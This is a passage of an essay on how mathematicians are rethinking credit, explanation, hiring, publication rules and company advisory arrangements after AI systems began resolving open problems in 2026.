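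An AI system then returns a grid of 446,224 signs, and a short program compares all 222,778 pairs of rows and finds no mistake. The problem would ordinarily now be closed, but under the label it would count as answered and still in need of an analysis, which anyone could supply.

If the analysis contains a recipe that also produces a grid of size 716, a program can check that grid too, and hardly anyone would dispute the credit. If it only describes how the agents searched, it should earn no credit. The decision is harder if the analysis shows that the search succeeded by luck and that the grid has no visible pattern. Other mathematicians would benefit from knowing this, but the person who posed the problem may feel that nobody has explained anything.

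Somebody has to decide such cases. The person who posed the problem knows best what it was for, but may be a rival of the solver or, like Erdős, may have died. Journal referees are more independent, but they are already overloaded. With two or three referees for each solution, as in First Proof's second batch, the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release would need between 744 and 1,116 reports. At a day per report, this is three to five years of one person's work. An AI judge would save that time, but companies could train their models to score well with it. The best arrangement is probably for the person who posed the problem to write the questions in advance, and for two outside specialists to put them to the solver in person and ask about a further case that the written analysis doesn't cover.

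Companies would not care about the label, whoever the judge was. OpenAI offered other people academic credit for Navier–Stokes and does not intend to claim the prize, so the threat of losing credit would hardly have deterred it. Newspapers would have reported the answer anyway. The label would be more useful to a student who wants to keep working on a problem after an AI system has answered it, if journals and hiring committees value the analysis.

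### Credit for explanations

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, wants explanations to have a status closer to that of new proofs. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, he defines a "motivated explanation" as work that mainly answers "how would you think of that?" Such work can be highly technical, so his proposal covers more than popularization.

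A proof can begin with an unexplained definition. A motivated explanation introduces a new idea only after showing the reader the problem it addresses, and it can start with a wrong idea and correct it. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes illustrates the difference. The proof multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list, adds 1 and shows that no prime on the list divides the result.

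A motivated explanation might start with the search for a number that isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5. All three divide their product, 30, so none of them divides 31. A reader may now guess that multiplying the first few primes and adding 1 always gives a prime. The explanation would then include the counterexample 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30,031, which is 59 × 509. The important point is that neither prime factor is among the six primes that were multiplied.

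Sanderson would judge such work by asking whether a reader can see where each new idea came from. He concedes that the answer isn't strictly yes or no, and that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations". He thinks mathematicians have to accept this if their real aim is understanding, because understanding is harder to define than proof.

Good explanations also take a lot of time. Sanderson's leading example is the *Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, which Timothy Gowers edited. Gowers estimated that it took half his working time for about five years, and said he probably wouldn't have had the chance to do it without a Fields Medal. A young mathematician who spent five years that way would risk ending up without a job.

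AI could undermine this proposal as it undermined credit for proofs. The mathematicians who simplified an AI paper on unit fractions found that AI writing improves considerably after several rounds of criticism. If models learn to write well-motivated explanations unaided, a good explanation will no longer show that its author understands the mathematics. It would still help readers, but hiring committees would need other evidence of understanding.

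### Hiring and promotion

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggest in *Mathematics of the Future* getting that evidence from people directly. They want the profession to abandon its "ownership culture", their term for its focus on priority and publication records. Departments would rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and collaborative work, and would no longer treat papers alone as decisive. A candidate can submit a paper she doesn't understand, but she would struggle to answer an hour of questions about it. However, committees would have to spend far more time on each candidate and might favour confident speakers.

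Tao made a similar diagnosis in his October slides, arguing that many of the field's institutions, traditions and incentives rest on the assumption that proofs are scarce. In the alternative, which he calls "Math 2.0", AI tools would help sustain the mathematical community and the role of understanding in applying mathematics to the real world. He set out the same vision at Harvard in November, where he called the future "quite bright", according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*.

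Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October and made more specific recommendations, which appear in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026). They want mathematicians to stop placing primary value on the first proof of a result, particularly if anyone could get the argument from an AI tool with little work. Departments would give credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics, posing new questions and maintaining shared projects. Departments would also value independent proofs and partial progress that overlapped with an AI result, which would protect a student whose thesis problem a company solved first.

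Job applicants normally describe the research they plan to do. The group suggests that departments might accept statements that leave out these plans, so that applicants could keep their best ideas secret. But hiring committees would then have less evidence that an applicant can choose a good problem, the skill Tao now considers most valuable.

Harvard CMSA admits that many of the changes may temporarily burden faculty, and it has no authority over departments. A student who spends a year explaining an AI proof is taking a risk until most of the places where she might apply have changed their criteria.

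Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago thinks such changes deserve more effort than attempts to influence AI companies. *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026) cites as a warning what happened after the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Daniel Gorenstein announced the classification in 1983, although one case took another two decades. Much of the interest in the subject faded because its famous problem seemed solved, even though rich questions remained, such as why the Monster, an enormous exceptional group, exists, which nobody had satisfactorily explained.

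Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon then began a revised version of the proof. Calegari wants people to be employed to do similar work on AI proofs and to look for the questions that remain. His example also makes it harder to blame AI, because people solved this problem over many years and most mathematicians still moved on. The classification has since been checked by machine, in a complete Lean version that Avigad lists and that the company Axiom announced on 26 October. The check made the theorem more certain, but mathematicians still have to work on questions like the one about the Monster.

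### Declarations and rules

On 2 June, before Tao's warning, 16 mathematicians published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which grew out of a 2025 workshop. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, which contains recommendations for researchers, institutions, governments and companies. Under its recommendations, mathematicians should remain responsible for the correctness, originality and interpretation of their work and clearly disclose their use of AI, according to the Lorentz Center, which hosted the workshop.

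These rules address two harms the declaration describes: AI arguments that look correct but aren't, and AI output that reuses published ideas without citing them. Disclosure takes an author almost no effort, but readers can't reliably detect when an author doesn't disclose. The responsibility rule doesn't fit papers without human authors, such as OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts. Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* quotes one of the declaration's supporters, who didn't expect every colleague to agree with all of it.

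Its 16 authors also hold that nobody should in principle need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a mathematical argument. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof meets that standard, since anyone can read it and run Lean. But the European Mathematical Society objected that outsiders could not use the model that found the proof. Its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), issued two days after the announcement, called this a "major problem" for open science and equal opportunity.

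The society also said mathematicians would have to resolve questions of authorship and credit, but it didn't propose how. It joined in celebrating the result and said OpenAI's strategy was closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng, whose work the paper cites. Lei and Ren later compared the two methods and found a larger difference than the society had implied.

arXiv has introduced the most concrete new rule: since 1 October, each person may submit at most two papers a month across all subjects. Rejected papers count, but papers that a co-author submits do not, as theHigherGeometer noted. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again to 40,363 by September 2026. Staff and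 moderators also had almost 9,000 support requests to handle that month.

The blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would get around the limit by taking turns to submit. In October, arXiv received 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was about 4 percent more than in September. Growth had averaged about 3 percent a month over the previous two years, so there is no sign that the limit slowed growth in its first month.

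The limit protects arXiv's moderators but does little to preserve good problems. It also makes arXiv impractical for a large AI release, since one person submitting OpenAI's 722 manuscripts at two a month would need about 30 years.

Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom argue in *AI and Mathematical Research* that blanket bans would not permanently stop the use of AI and might drive it to places where nobody can observe it. They want unpublished research to be protected by default, and a rule against exploiting privileged access to other people's research. Default protection would reverse the usual terms for individual AI accounts, under which mathematicians often have to opt out of having their data used for training. Neither proposal would stop a company from acting on a rumour.

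Avigad reported that mathematics departments, journal boards and professional societies had held emergency meetings and adopted their own policies by mid-November. Mathematicians may therefore have to follow different rules for different journals.

### Advice for the companies

OpenAI's response to the Fields medallists' declaration led to AGMAI, an advisory group whose recommendations the company later drew on. OpenAI had first approached some mathematicians about an external advisory board. They and the company agreed to form an independent group instead, according to AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AGMAI's nine members are unpaid and can't make decisions at any company.

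Some mathematicians suspected that the group was too close to OpenAI. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) replied that OpenAI had not contacted all nine members, that nobody else takes part in their conversations, and that they have signed nothing limiting their public statements beyond ordinary confidentiality. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides their technical support.

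AGMAI asked mathematicians for advice and received more than 600 replies. In its recommendations of 29 September, it first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models. If they continue, it recommends that before releasing a proof that nobody understands, they search the literature for related ideas and have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper. They should then deposit the proof in a repository that no AI company controls, and not use it as marketing.

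The group also wants companies to pay for people to understand the proofs. Existing nonprofits would distribute the money, so that neither the companies nor AGMAI would choose which research to support. This would shift some of the cost of understanding an unexplained proof back to the company that released it. But funding can't produce experts quickly, and if it follows the companies' results, it may draw young mathematicians away from questions of their own.

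AGMAI wants companies to release significant results as soon as possible, but also to put more work into citations and writing first. A quick release leaves other people with bad papers, but the longer a company spends improving them, the longer those people keep working on problems it has already solved.

AGMAI would also like companies to give mathematicians fairer access to their best models. Capucci (2026), who summarized the advice with approval, said this would help mathematics more than the companies' own results do. It would make competition fairer, but good problems might disappear even faster if thousands more people had such models.

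### What OpenAI did

On 21 September, the day AGMAI announced itself, OpenAI said its internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* describes internal discussions about how best to inform mathematicians so that they could prepare. OpenAI therefore gave 15 days' notice of the October release, but the announcement did not name the problems, so a doctoral student could not tell whether hers was among them.

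Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields Medallist, had expected the release to cover a few of his favourite questions. Instead, it contained claimed solutions to every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. "Not all at once. Not with such nonchalance", he wrote, in a reaction that Calegari quotes. Listing the problems in advance would have lessened the surprise, but it might also have led people to rush to publish before OpenAI did.

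The table compares AGMAI's requests with what OpenAI had done by early December. The entries on prompts and failed attempts summarize its October release.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Published results on 372 problems from an internal model a week later | Not followed |
| Publish prompts, time and cost for each result | Published prompts for ten results and average computing for most others | Partly done |
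| Say how many problems the model failed to solve | Gave the number tried, but no list of failures | Partly done |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Released full or partial Lean versions for 235 of the 372 problems, by Avigad's count | Partly done |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives | Promised |
| Cite earlier ideas and write readable papers | Committed to better citations and writing in future releases | Promised |
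| Pay for work on understanding the proofs | No fund appears to exist | No known action |

OpenAI had been consulting AGMAI, but the group published its recommendations only a week before the release, which left the company little time to rewrite hundreds of papers. It could have waited, but mathematicians would then have had to guess which problems it had solved. Calegari found "tremendous ideas" in the papers but called them "atrociously written" and said they violated mathematicians' expectations about attribution.

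OpenAI has had several chances to keep its promise of better papers. It released results on the Kakeya conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis and Yang–Mills theory on 26 October, according to Avigad, and announced the matrix multiplication and exotic sphere results later. Nobody seems to have compared the writing and citations in these papers with those in the 6 October papers, which would be a fair test because the company chose this commitment itself.

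OpenAI's free accounts for academic researchers help those who would otherwise pay for their own subscriptions. But the accounts did not give mathematicians access to the internal model behind the October results while OpenAI was trying it on their problems.

Consultation had some effect, mainly on requests that were easy for OpenAI to grant. Publishing ten prompts doesn't slow its research or reveal much to competitors, but OpenAI would lose some of its most effective publicity if it kept its best models away from open problems. Calegari's advice to concentrate on hiring, publishing and training is therefore sensible, because mathematicians control those themselves.

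### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

AGMAI member Melanie Matchett Wood said that the group would advise any AI company that wanted help, not just OpenAI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026). Anthropic does not appear to have taken up the offer or responded to the recommendations in public. Alpöge's November release of the Riemann proof lacked the readable paper and the prompts that AGMAI had asked for, and there is no sign of money to help people understand the proof.

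Google DeepMind has been less involved in the autumn's disputes. It published its failures on the Erdős problems in February, seven months before AGMAI asked companies to do so. In October 2025 it also began a programme with Google's charitable arm that gives five research institutes funding and access to its mathematical AI systems. The programme predates Tao's warning by almost a year, but it seems to be the closest any of the three companies has come to the funding that AGMAI wants.
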